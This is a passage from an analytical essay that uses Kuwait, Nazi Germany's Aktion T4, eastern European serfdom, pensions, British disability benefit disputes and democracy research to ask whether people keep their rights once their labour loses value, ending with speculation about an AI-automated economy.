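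When Iran began to attack Kuwait in February 2026, the government paused its weekly announcements and softened its language. Days after the ceasefire in April, it withdrew citizenship from more than 2,000 people. Bonaparte had likewise kept emancipation in place until he expected peace with Britain. A pause of a few weeks is weak evidence, since officials may simply have been busy with the war, but it is what we would expect if a government feels it needs its people's loyalty more when under attack.

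### Does oil hinder democracy?

To estimate how much oil affects democracy, Michael Ross compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He found that countries that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies scored lower on a ten-point democracy scale five years later, after allowing for their earlier scores, income, Muslim share of the population and other differences. He estimated that oil would lower the score of a country as dependent on it as Kuwait was in 1995 by 1.5 points. He also found some support for three possible reasons: such governments tax little and spend freely, they can afford more repression, and oil wealth does less than other kinds of growth to move people into education and skilled work.

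Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo thought that such comparisons could mislead. Kuwait has more oil than Denmark and is less democratic, but it was also less democratic before anyone found the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared oil producers with resource-poor neighbours to estimate how the producers might have developed without oil. They found no sign that resources led to authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests more resources were associated with slightly more democracy.

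In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that these long series mix two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, as Kuwait had done by 1975, and collected far more of the money. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing oil's effect to change around that time, and found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since then, but not before.

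Their explanation is plausible, because the effect should depend on the government's income from oil, not on the amount of oil in the ground. One could object that they looked for a break after seeing that the longer series showed no effect. But nationalisation gives them a reason to expect a break, and the decades since the 1970s are more relevant to a government that can collect most of the profits. Kuwait fits the dates imperfectly, because its merchants had lost their influence well before 1975, since even the company's payments were huge for so small a state.

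### Norway and the rights that came first

Oil could hinder democracy by destroying existing rights or by keeping autocrats in power, so that new rights never develop. The evidence is much stronger for the effect on autocracies. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark tested the two effects separately in *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Autocracies that came to depend more on resources became less likely to turn into democracies, but greater dependence had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived.

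Norway is the best-known example of a country that remained a democracy after growing rich from oil. It adopted its constitution in 1814, had parliamentary government from 1884 and gave women the vote in 1913. Oil companies made the first major find in its waters in 1969. By then the country had competing parties, independent courts and a professional civil service, and voters could remove a government that squandered the money. Parliament created a fund for the revenue in 1990, and since 2001 governments have aimed to spend only the fund's expected real return, which they now put at 3% a year. By 2025 the fund held around 20 trillion kroner, or about $2 trillion. The spending rule is only a guideline, so it depends on the main parties keeping to it.

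Norway's example is less reassuring about how a state treats people it no longer needs. Money from the fund pays for between a fifth and a quarter of the government's budget, and taxes on the mainland economy pay for most of the rest. Most adults work, nearly all of them outside the oil industry. Norway is therefore not a rentier state by Beblawi's test, and its government still has most of the material reasons to respect its citizens that it had in 1960. This is partly because its institutions saved the money abroad, which kept the state dependent on taxpayers.

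Venezuela had a weaker start and did worse. It was a democracy for four decades after 1958, and oil money helped to finance it. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, then used oil money to weaken the institutions that could restrain him. When staff at the state oil company went on strike in 2002–03, his government dismissed about 18,000 of them and kept the industry running. When a government lives on oil, few people can threaten its income by striking, and Chávez was able to replace many of them. Economic mismanagement and distrust of the old parties also contributed, so the loss of rights cannot be attributed to oil alone. The case is still a reason not to treat the average result of Wiens and colleagues as a guarantee.

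Kuwait is between these cases. Its citizens held political rights for about sixty years, long enough to count as established, so they have lost real rights since 2024. But the emir had always chosen the government, and earlier emirs had twice suspended parliament without losing power. Unlike Norwegians before 1969, Kuwaitis could never vote their rulers out. For an established democracy, Kuwait is mainly a warning about what a ruler can do once elections no longer threaten him and he does not need his people's taxes. It is weaker evidence on whether oil money alone could bring a democracy to that point, because no democracy has yet depended on oil as heavily as Kuwait while leaving most of the work to foreigners.

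## The rights of people who cannot work: disabled people and pensioners

Kuwait can manage without most of its citizens' work, but those citizens are able to work, whereas many old, ill and disabled people cannot work or can earn very little. Their treatment in the twentieth century ranged from mass murder in Germany to decades of expanding pensions and legal protection in most rich countries, so something besides the value of their labour must explain the difference.

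### The argument that care costs too much

The German killing programme had a forerunner in *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*. In it, Binding and Hoche (1920) asked whether some lives had lost all value, both to the people living them and to society, and whether the law should let others end them. Karl Binding, a jurist, contrasted the young men who had died in the First World War with the inmates of asylums, some of whose lives he thought had "negative value". But he thought nobody should be allowed to kill a person who wanted to live, and that relatives or guardians should need permission in each case.

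The psychiatrist Alfred Hoche sent a questionnaire to German asylums and found that caring for a person he classed as an "idiot" cost an average of 1,300 marks a year. He estimated that institutions held 20,000 to 30,000 such people, which implies a total of 26 to 39 million marks a year, and complained that thousands of nurses could have been doing productive work. He wrote that whether this spending was justified had not been an urgent question in prosperous times, but he compared Germany now to a difficult expedition with no room for people who could not pull their weight. He still wanted to care for physically disabled people and anyone who might recover, and would have allowed the killing only of people he called "mentally dead".

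The tract met considerable opposition. Robert Jay Lifton, in *Life Unworthy of Life*, thinks that most German psychiatrists and doctors did not share its view before 1933. But an essay on NJN Network (2021) reports that how radical the debate was varied with the state of the economy. It also reports that in the early 1920s the head of a home for mentally disabled children in Saxony surveyed the parents, asking whether they would agree to a painless death for their child if experts found the condition incurable. Of those who answered, 119 said yes and 43 said no.

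The historian Paul Weindling writes that Adolf Hitler attacked the welfare state in 1929 because he believed that spending on disabled and mentally ill people threatened the nation's racial health. Officials had drafted a sterilisation plan in 1932, before Hitler came to power, according to *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on the history of medicine. His government issued a sterilisation law on 14 July 1933. Doctors forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people under it, and Medical Independent's *Psychiatry Berlin and Aktion T4* estimates that at least 5,000 died from complications.

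Propaganda about the cost of care also reached schools. Mother Jones' *The Forgotten History of Disabled Children Under Nazism* quotes an arithmetic problem in which an asylum cost 6 million Reichsmarks to build and a house cost 15,000. Pupils had to work out how many houses the state could have built for the price of the asylum. (The answer is 400.)

### How doctors chose the victims of Aktion T4

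In August 1939 the Interior Ministry ordered midwives and doctors to report disabled children up to the age of three, according to *Historic review*, a history of child neurology in Germany. In October Hitler signed a letter authorising his doctor, Karl Brandt, and a party official, Philipp Bouhler, to organise the killing of patients whom doctors judged incurable. He backdated it to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. The killing of asylum patients later became known as Aktion T4, after its office at Tiergartenstraße 4 in Berlin. No statute authorised it, so patients still had a legal right to life while doctors working for the state murdered them.

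The asylums filled in a registration form for each patient. T4-Denkmal's *The registration form procedure*, on the website of the Berlin memorial to the victims, explains that three doctors from a pool of forty each received a copy and marked it with a red plus if the patient was to die or a blue minus if the patient was to live. A senior doctor decided when they disagreed. The office registered more than 200,000 patients and had killed at least 70,273 people by August 1941.

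Hohendorf (2002) described a plan to analyse 3,000 of the patients' files in order to separate economic motives from eugenic ones, meaning the wish to stop people from passing on supposedly bad genes. According to T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*, the ability to work was a decisive criterion, while it made no practical difference whether an illness was hereditary. Asylum patients had always worked in the workshops and on the farms, and those who could do so productively and without supervision were the most likely to survive. Patients who could only weave mats or glue bags were in much greater danger, as were those who were bedridden or disruptive. More than half of the victims were women, mainly because the asylums rated their work lower than men's.

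The regime extended the same test to other people. T4-Denkmal's *Groups of victims* reports that from 1941 the programme's doctors selected concentration camp prisoners to be killed if they were unable to work. They selected others because they were Jewish or because the regime considered them "asocial". The regime had also brought forced labourers from eastern Europe to Germany because it needed workers. From 1943, when these labourers became too sick or exhausted to work, the office sent them to institutions that would kill them.

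### Cost, racial ideology and war

The files are better evidence of whom the doctors chose than of why the state decided to kill anyone. A statistician working for the programme calculated that the 70,273 deaths would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, or roughly 3.50 Reichsmarks per person per day. The annual saving was less than a tenth of one per cent of Germany's national income at the time, and a government spending enormous sums on a war did not need it.

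The timing also doesn't fit a purely economic explanation. Hoche's argument was already circulating in the early 1920s and early 1930s, when Germany was poorest, but no government acted on it. The killing began in 1939, when the country had full employment. Other countries with expensive asylums went through the Depression without murdering their patients.

Racial ideology must therefore be a large part of the explanation. Consider the Source NY's *Nazi Euthanasia Program* notes that eugenic ideas were international, but that in Germany after 1933 they became a guiding purpose of the state. The sterilisation law selected people by heredity, whether or not they could work, which makes little sense as a way to save money on asylums. T4-Denkmal's *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«* adds that advocates of killing disabled children tended to argue from heredity, but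 that the argument for killing was otherwise mainly economic.

War gave the planners a further motive, since Bouhler told doctors that the killings would free hospital space. It also helped them hide the killings. Because Germany was a dictatorship, no parliament, court or free newspaper could stop them. Ideology probably made the regime willing to kill disabled people, and dictatorship and war gave it the opportunity. The value of labour then mattered because nobody in power lost anything when a patient who could not work died, whereas a Bohemian landlord had to keep his serfs alive to get any work out of them.

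### The protest of August 1941

On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, told his congregation that the state was murdering patients because officials considered them unproductive. He warned that if the state could do that, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home disabled. People secretly copied the sermon, and British aircraft dropped it over Germany as a leaflet. On 24 August Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of asylum patients. Leading Nazis did not punish Galen because they feared that doing so would turn Catholics in the region against the war effort.

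It is uncertain how much the protest achieved. According to The Conversation (2023), the programme had already met its quota of 70,000 victims, and most of its staff then moved on to the "final solution", the murder of Europe's Jews. Doctors and nurses then continued the killing of disabled people in ordinary hospitals, using drugs and starvation, and the murder of disabled children also continued. Pearce, in *Remembering the ‘Unwanted’ Victims*, puts the number of victims between 1939 and 1945 at some 200,000 in Germany and Austria and at least 100,000 in the rest of occupied Europe. Aktion T4 killed 70,273 people before the halt, little more than a third of the German and Austrian total.

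The patients had no leverage over the government, but Galen's listeners had some because it needed them as soldiers and workers. To the extent that the protest protected patients, it did so because the government depended on other people, who could imagine themselves or their relatives in an asylum.

### Pensions and disability rights

Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908, twelve years before Binding and Hoche's tract. The Old Age Pensions Act gave people over 70 with low incomes up to five shillings a week from general taxation, even if they had never paid in. Many poor old people had previously depended on poor relief, and a man who took it lost his vote. The Act stated that receiving a pension would not disqualify anyone from voting, though most of the first pensioners were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections.

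Pensions have since become one of the largest items of public spending. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* puts them at 8.8% of national income on average in 32 mostly rich countries in 2023–24. That is about a hundred times the share Nazi Germany hoped to save by killing asylum patients. Pension spending was 15.5% of national income in Italy, 7.6% in the United Kingdom, 5.2% in the United States and 1.7% in South Korea, whose pension system is still young. The OECD expects the average to reach 10.0% by 2050.

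Disabled people gained comparable legal protection much later. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 banned discrimination in employment, public services and businesses open to the public. It followed years of organising. In 1977 activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for almost a month to make the government enforce an earlier law, and in March 1990 some left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol. Congress passed the Act by large majorities. Many supporters also argued that it would help disabled people find jobs and live without benefits, so the Act is only partly an example of rights for people whose labour nobody wants.

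The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. It recognises rights to life, political participation and an adequate standard of living, none of which depends on being able to work. Most countries have ratified it. The United States signed it, but in 2012 the Senate fell a few votes short of the two-thirds needed for ratification. The convention leaves enforcement mostly to national governments, so how far people can use these rights varies a great deal.

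### Why working people pay for those who do not work

Pensioners can vote, and there are more of them every year. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) reports that member countries had 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000 and 33 in 2025, and projects 52 by 2050. Older people are about a quarter of adults now and would be about a third by then. Governments have reason to fear losing their votes, but pensioners still need allies to win an election. Their votes also cannot explain the 1908 law, because most of the people it helped could not vote.

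Voting power may explain who bears the cost of ageing. The OECD notes that many governments have limited future spending by raising the pension age and cutting future retirees' benefits relative to wages. Its figures imply that by 2050 the number of older people per person of working age will rise by nearly 60%, while the share of national income spent on pensions will rise by only about 14%. Spending per older person would then fall by more than a quarter relative to output per person of working age. Today's pensioners lose little from such reforms, and most of the loss falls on people who are decades from retirement and may not be paying attention.

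Working people might also support pensions because they expect to need one. Suppose 100 workers each pay 10 a year, and the government divides the money among 33 pensioners, who get about 30 each. A worker who pays for 45 years and draws a pension for 20 puts in 450 and gets back about 600. With 52 pensioners, each gets about 19 a year, and the same worker gets back only about 385. This ignores wage growth, which would improve the return. As the population ages, there are fewer workers for each pensioner, so this self-interested reason to support pensions weakens.

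The same self-interest protects people disabled from birth less well than people disabled by an accident or a stroke, which could still happen to any healthy adult. Hoche made a similar distinction. He thought people who lost their minds late in life had earned gratitude and affection that those disabled from birth had not, and that the law should judge the two groups differently. His conclusion was monstrous, but he may have been right that many people feel a stronger obligation to those who once worked beside them.

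Family ties give workers another reason to pay to support people who cannot work. Without public pensions, many workers would have to support their parents themselves, and in 1908 many women who could not vote had sons who could. But the survey of parents in Saxony suggests that families are an unreliable defence, at least when care is a heavy burden and experts describe a child as hopeless. Good public services may make it easier for relatives to defend someone, because they no longer carry the burden alone.

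Past contributions give people a different kind of claim. Germany had introduced contributory old-age pensions in 1889, and the Nazi government went on paying them to most retired workers while it murdered asylum patients. Neither group was producing much, but the retired workers had paid contributions and had relatives in the factories and the army who expected pensions of their own. Contributions are not essential, as the British pensions of 1908 showed. Australia's public pension is also means-tested and non-contributory. It costs only 2.4% of national income, but Australians must also save for retirement privately, so we cannot tell from the comparison with Italy whether contributions make a pension safer.

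Most of these supports depend on a majority who work and pay. Workers make pension contributions from their wages, and most public systems spend that money on current pensioners, so a later generation of workers has to fund the contributors' own pensions. The insurance motive requires those who pay to expect that they will receive support one day. Relatives can help only if they have income or influence. People can vote without having a job, but the support they vote for still requires some income to tax, whether it comes from wages or from AI. Moral belief does not need a working majority either, and it probably helped to bring about both the pensions of 1908 and the convention of 2006, but it is easier to act on when most people are earning.

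### Britain's dispute over disability benefits

In 2025 the British government tried to cut benefits for disabled people of working age. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of disability, whether or not the claimant has a job. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, includes a health element for those whose condition limits their ability to work. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies briefing *Changes to the Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill* (2025), spending on working-age health benefits had risen from £36 billion in 2019–20 to £52 billion in 2024–25 and was on course to reach £66 billion by 2029–30. The government wanted to make PIP harder to get and to reduce the health element, which would have saved £5.5 billion a year by 2029–30 and about twice that in the long run.

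More than 120 MPs signed an amendment against the bill (Self, 2026, *How Keir Starmer's 2025 welfare rebels responded to the Milburn review*). They included over a quarter of the governing Labour Party's MPs. Ministers first promised that the new PIP rules would not apply to existing claimants. This was not enough, and on 1 July, 90 minutes before the vote, they postponed the PIP changes until after a review. Forty-nine Labour MPs still voted against the bill. The government, which had a majority of 165, won by 75 votes (Benefits and Work, *UC and PIP bill third reading*). The IFS's itemised estimate of the annual saving fell from £5.3 billion to £2.7 billion after the first concession and to £0.2 billion after the second.

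The little that was left came from offsetting changes. The law raised the basic rate of Universal Credit but halved and froze the health element for most new claimants from April 2026. Citizens Advice's *Not so Universal* estimated that 730,000 disabled people would receive an average of £3,000 a year less than under the old rules. Existing claimants kept their money, so the loss, as with pensions, fell mainly on people who were not yet receiving the benefit. Most of them could not have known in 2025 that they would need it, so they had no reason to write to their MP.

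The government retreated because MPs who would not themselves lose money sided with the claimants, some out of conviction and some perhaps out of concern for their seats. Claimants could not have forced the retreat by withholding their labour. At about the same time, the government also backed away from its plan to restrict pensioners' winter fuel payments. Both groups relied on elections and on a parliament that could defeat a minister, which German patients did not have in 1939 and Kuwaitis have not had since 2024.

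The victory may not last. In November 2026 a government-commissioned review by the former minister Alan Milburn recommended new benefit cuts for people under 25. Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Benefit cuts for disabled young people risk Milburn's welcome ambition* calculates that the cuts would reach £3.6 billion a year by 2036–37, about half of what young people would otherwise receive from the affected benefits. Most would lose the health element altogether, and far fewer would qualify for help with extra costs, although a few with severe disabilities would receive more than the present maximum. Disability News Service's *Most Labour MPs appear to accept Milburn's arguments for huge cuts* (2026) reported that most Labour backbenchers seemed to accept the case for the cuts, which would help pay for employment support. Several of the 2025 rebels are now ministers.

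Milburn's aim is to get more young people into work, so in this case a demand for labour is a reason to reduce a benefit. The foundation doubts that the cut would achieve this, because similar past cuts increased poverty and had little or even a negative effect on employment. The government's own review of PIP recommended a new assessment while continuing to pay the benefit in cash, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026). Ministers have promised to respond to both reviews before they publish a White Paper, a formal statement of planned legislation, in early 2027.

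## What the cases share, where they differ, and what evidence from many countries adds

Disabled people in Britain kept most of their benefits in 2025 because elected politicians took their side. Most of the people who lost rights in the other cases had nobody in power willing or able to do that. The seven losses compare as follows:

| Case | Right | What supported it | What changed | Value of the holders' labour | How they lost it | How long the loss lasted | What restored it |
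|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | Freedom to move and, in Estonia, to own land | Agreed terms, custom, lords' need for settlers | Lords and rulers began returning runaways | Rose | In practice first in Estonia, by statute first in Russia | Over 400 years in Estonia | Abolition by the nobles' assembly in 1816, without land |
| Korea | Daughters' equal inheritance | Custom, the law code, plentiful land | Land became scarce and Confucian rites spread | Probably fell | Families stopped following the code | About 300 years | Women's campaigns and democratisation, then a law of 1989 |
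| Guadeloupe | Freedom from slavery, citizenship | Revolutionary principle, need for soldiers | A new regime made peace with Britain | Rose on plantations, fell in the army | Military force, then orders that avoided the word "slave" | 46 years | A new republic in 1848 |
| Scottish Highlands | Customary claim to land | Landlords' need for soldiers and kelp workers | Both needs ended and sheep farmers offered more rent | Fell | Evictions, which the law already allowed | Up to a century or so | Rent strikes, publicity and votes, then the Act of 1886 |
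| American South | Black men's vote | The Fifteenth Amendment, the Republican Party, the army | The party and the army withdrew | Stayed high | Violence, then state laws that did not mention race | About 70 years | Protest, Northern votes, federal enforcement from 1965 |
| Kuwait | Elected parliament, secure citizenship | The 1962 constitution, the ruler's need for support against Iraq | A new emir took a narrower view of who was Kuwaiti | Stayed low | Decrees | Since 2024 | Nothing so far |
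| Germany | Asylum patients' right to life | Criminal law, most doctors' beliefs | Dictatorship, racial ideology, war | Stayed low | Secret killing without a statute | 1939–45 | Germany's defeat, for those still alive |

### Why need, leverage and belief each fall short

If people kept their rights only because someone needed their labour, they should have lost them when that labour lost its value. This clearly happened in the Highlands and may have happened in Korea. But peasants in eastern Europe and plantation workers in Guadeloupe lost their freedom when their work was worth more than before, and Black workers in the South lost rights while landowners still depended on them. The explanation accounts no better for gains in rights. Crofters won security of tenure when landlords had no use for them, Britain gave pensions to people over 70, and Kuwaiti women gained the vote from a state funded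 by oil.

Being needed seems to protect people mainly by giving them leverage, and it helped those who could refuse to cooperate. Kuwait's pearl merchants could sail to Bahrain, Black soldiers in Saint-Domingue could change sides, and North Carolina's school superintendent worried that Black families might move north. Lords also needed their serfs, but because the serfs could not leave, that need was a reason to use force.

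Leverage explains the cases better. Korean families made concessions to younger brothers, whose participation in the new rites they wanted, but none to sisters. Saint-Domingue had a large army of former slaves and stayed free, while Guadeloupe had few soldiers and did not. But this explanation can easily become circular, because after any loss one can say that the holders of the right had too little leverage. It is informative only if someone could have measured the leverage beforehand. Louisiana is a hard case by that standard, since large numbers of Black men were registered to vote there until the state changed its rules. The first British pensioners are another hard case, since they had little leverage of their own.

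In Germany and Kuwait, belief can explain the loss of rights and economic need cannot, because official ideas about who belonged had changed but the value of people's work had not. Belief explains the timing of losses less well, because the doctrine in Korea and the ruler in France were in place well before rights were lost. The Swedish crown disapproved of Estonian serfdom but could not end it.

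A combination of the three explanations fits the cases better than any one alone. Material gain or ideology gave powerful people a motive to remove a right, and the leverage of the right's holders or their allies determined whether anyone could stop them. A fall in the value of people's labour can weaken their leverage, and it changes what others gain by removing their rights. In the Highlands, it weakened people's leverage and strengthened the motive to remove their rights. In the American South, mechanisation weakened that motive because planters no longer gained much by keeping workers dependent.

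### What recurs

In most of the cases, the people who lost rights had no say in the decision. Peasants did not sit in the parliaments that restricted their movement, and few Highland tenants could vote before 1884. Kuwait's emir closed the assembly before the mass withdrawals of citizenship began. Black Southerners did have the vote, and their opponents targeted it first.

The people who lost rights also had no outside enforcer able and willing to overrule those who stood to gain. The Korean state upheld widows' adoptions against their in-laws but did not protect daughters against their brothers. In 1903 the US Supreme Court told Black citizens of Alabama to seek relief from the state or from Congress. Several groups regained rights when an enforcer appeared, such as the Crofters Commission or the federal examiners who registered voters in Mississippi.

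Rights often disappeared in practice while the law stayed the same. Korea's equal-shares rule was still in the code in 1821, the Fifteenth Amendment has been in force since 1870, and no German statute authorised the murder of patients. Anyone watching only for repeals would have missed all three. In Russia and Kuwait, by contrast, the state changed the rules openly. Kuwait's government also left most citizens' benefits in place but moved people out of the category entitled to them, as Richepance did in Guadeloupe by demanding individual deeds of manumission.

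Most of the losses outlived the people who suffered them, and the recoveries were usually incomplete, as in Estonia and the Highlands.

### What seven losses cannot show

These cases are in the table because people lost rights, so they are a poor guide to how often such losses happen. Suppose labour lost much of its value in 100 societies, and people lost rights in 10 of them. A historian who studied only those 10 would find a fall in the value of labour before every loss of rights, although the risk was only one in ten. Including the gains in Scotland, Britain and Kuwait corrects for this a little, but those cases weren't chosen at random either.

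The features that recur, such as exclusion from political power, raise a similar problem. Before the twentieth century almost everybody was excluded, including people who kept their freedoms. English peasants, for example, had no vote when serfdom declined after the Black Death. To show that exclusion makes people more likely to lose their freedoms, one would have to compare how often people with and without political power lost them.

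Few of the cases involved a democracy with universal suffrage, and none of the major losses happened in one that was working normally. German men and women could vote in the Weimar Republic, but the killing began six years after Hitler had destroyed it. The closest examples are the recent American rulings on voting rights and the British dispute over benefits, where the losses were much smaller and politicians reversed some of them. This is mildly encouraging about democracy, but both countries still need most of their people to work, so we cannot tell from them how well democracy would protect rights if that need disappeared.

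Finally, several causes occurred at the same time in these cases, as when France made peace with Britain, so their effects are hard to separate. Studies of many countries can separate them somewhat better, and they also include places where people lost no rights.

### Rights that come with an organisation

Chilton and Versteeg's later book, which they summarise in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, supports their hypothesis about organisations. Countries whose constitutions protect the right to unionise, the right to form political parties or freedom of religion tend to respect those rights more. They found no such association for free speech, freedom of movement, education, health care or the ban on torture.

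In their explanation, citizens can punish a government for violating a right only if they agree that it has done so and enough of them act. Agreement is hard when people have different views on, say, which limits on speech are acceptable. Action is hard because a person who would join a march of 100,000 may sensibly stay at home if only 50 others are likely to come. A union or a church can persuade its members that a violation has occurred and assure each of them that the others will turn up. It also has its own survival at stake, unlike a loose collection of people who value free speech.

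Chilton and Versteeg think this works in autocracies as well, because many autocrats want to appear to follow the constitution. But they describe constitutional rights as "speed bumps", which slow a government that is determined to repress people but don't stop it. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries with strong unions may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions. In that case, the unions would deserve more of the credit than the text.

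The historical cases fit the theory reasonably well. Korean brothers had lineage associations while sisters had none, and the crofters had land-reform associations and then a party. The bishop who denounced the murder of German patients had the backing of a church, though the patients had no organisation of their own. Among unions, churches and parties, only unions get much of their power from members' jobs. The other two can recruit people who do not work.

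### Whether human rights treaties change conduct

Most human rights treaties are weakly enforced, so they may not supply the outside enforcer that many of the cases lacked. Early statistical work on their effects was discouraging. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly four decades and found that ratifying a treaty was often associated with no improvement, and sometimes with worse conduct than otherwise expected. A government may ratify because doing so brings praise and requires little in return.

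Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found that human rights treaties had more effect in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She argues that people there had both a reason to invoke a treaty and enough leverage, through courts or protest, to have some chance of succeeding. Treaties often added little to existing protections in stable democracies, and few people could use them in stable autocracies.

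Christopher Fariss questioned the data behind the gloomier results in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014). Monitors have become better at finding abuses and stricter about what they count. If a report in 1980 mentioned only killings by the police and a report in 2010 also covered beatings, a country could score worse without having changed. After adjusting for this, Fariss found that countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture treated people better than countries that had not. This is a correlation, and governments that intend to behave well may be the most likely to ratify. None of this research suggests that a treaty can restrain a government when its own people are unable to.

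### The income above which democracies did not fall

Wealth has a stronger record than treaties. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, with an income per person of $6,055 in 1975 (in 1985 prices). The 32 democracies above that level lasted a combined 736 years, including 252 years of economic crisis, and none fell. Of the 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell. A democracy with an income per person below $1,000 had a one-in-eight chance of falling in any year.

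Wealth did not create democracies as reliably as it sustained them. Dictatorships survived for years in rich countries such as Singapore and East Germany. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that democracies arise for many reasons, and that those which happen to arise in rich countries last. They suggest that comfortable people gain less from seizing everything, and that a rich country would take longer to rebuild the capital destroyed in a fight for power. Rich countries also have better-educated citizens, and education did help democracies last in their data, but income mattered much more.

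The threshold has not held since. Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* counts four breakdowns above it: Russia in 2004, Venezuela in 2008, Thailand in 2014 and Turkey in 2016. Turkey's income was nearly twice what Argentina's had been in 1975. *Debate: Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) recognises only Turkey and the Maldives as exceptions. It uses different data and excludes oil income, which matters for Russia and Venezuela.

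Even so, they found that income was the best predictor of survival among 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They estimate that a typical democracy of the early twenty-first century has a 60% chance of lasting another 20 years if its non-oil income is $5,000 per person, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. Rich democracies may share other advantages, such as long-established institutions or powerful allies, so income may not explain the whole difference.

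A democracy can also survive while its citizens lose some of their rights. Political scientists call this backsliding, and it usually means that an elected leader weakens the courts, the press or the legislature. Brownlee and Miao found that democracy survived in 22 of the 30 countries that backslid between 2000 and 2019. They also cite an analysis of the period since 1900 in which more than two-thirds of backsliding democracies eventually broke down, so the survival rate depends a good deal on the period and the definition used.

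Wealth gives less protection against backsliding than against breakdown. *Democratic decline is a global phenomenon, even in wealthy nations* (Dean, 2024) reports on a study that identified episodes of decline in nearly 40 countries since 1990, half of them above the old income threshold. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) compared democracies from 1995 to 2020, when 22 countries went through democratic erosion, and found that inequality predicted erosion better than national income did. In its model, the chance of erosion in a given year is 4% for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

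Moving from the median level of inequality to the 75th percentile raised the risk of erosion more than twice as much as moving from median income to the 25th percentile. The result held in more than 100 versions of the analysis. But 22 countries is a small number, and unequal countries differ from equal ones in other ways, so the result does not show that reducing inequality would prevent erosion.

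### Decline in countries that still need their workers

The most detailed figures on the current decline come from the V-Dem Institute, which asks more than 4,200 experts to rate political institutions around the world. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Several countries are close to the line between the two, so the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Democracy was declining in 44 countries, up from 12 in 2005, and improving in 18.

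The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy, a category that requires effective checks on the executive as well as fair elections. Its score for the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, while its scores for elections stayed stable. Nord and colleagues record only six larger one-year falls in any country's overall score since 2000, five of which followed military coups.

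The size of the global decline in democracy depends partly on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy is 10% below its 2012 peak and back to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, largely because of India and the United States. Before the latest declines, the political scientist Treisman argued that global democracy was still near its all-time high. He attributed almost all of the decline to countries with low incomes and new institutions, which Przeworski and Limongi would expect to be fragile. The United States does not fit that description. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that older, more historical theories would have pointed to the risk there.

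V-Dem's figures also allow a rough check on the theory that organised groups defend their rights better. Over the past decade, freedom of expression has declined substantially in 44 countries and freedom of association in only 24, which fits the theory. But repression of civil society organisations has worsened in 39 countries, and the use of torture in 33. The theory can partly explain this, because Chilton and Versteeg expect unions, parties and churches to resist better than human rights groups do. The comparison is crude in any case, since V-Dem measures how governments behave, whatever their constitutions promise.

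Almost all of this decline happened while governments and employers still needed people's work, since no country has yet replaced most of its workers with machines. A fall in the value of labour therefore cannot be the main cause. Rights can weaken while their economic foundation remains, as happened in the South in the 1890s.

### Wealth that does not come from work

The finding that rich democracies survive comes from countries whose wealth depended on their people's work. Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil, and Brownlee and Miao did not count oil rents as part of a country's wealth. The research on oil states found that existing democracies have mostly survived growing dependence on oil, but few of them came close to depending on it entirely. We can therefore infer little from the income threshold about a country that grows rich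 on AI while most of its people have no paid work.

Whether such wealth would protect democracy depends on why wealth protected it before. Przeworski and Limongi's explanation assumes that the people who might fight over the state are already comfortable. It does not mention labour, so it could also apply to an automated economy if people there were comfortable. But if the income from AI went to a few owners, average income could be very high while most people were poor and had little to lose. The country would also be extremely unequal, and Rau and Stokes associate inequality with erosion.

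Seizing power might also do less economic damage. Someone who takes over an economy of factories and offices needs the staff to keep working, and they may refuse. Automated plants and data centres could keep running with a few loyal technicians, much as Venezuela's oil industry survived the dismissal of its strikers. Fighting could still destroy a lot of expensive equipment, so this part of the protection would not disappear altogether.

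According to an older argument, dictatorship becomes unworkable as an economy grows more complex, because employers and officials come to depend on the willing cooperation of skilled people. AI could remove that dependence. But losing it might matter less than it seems, since Przeworski and Limongi found little evidence that economic development brings dictatorships down.

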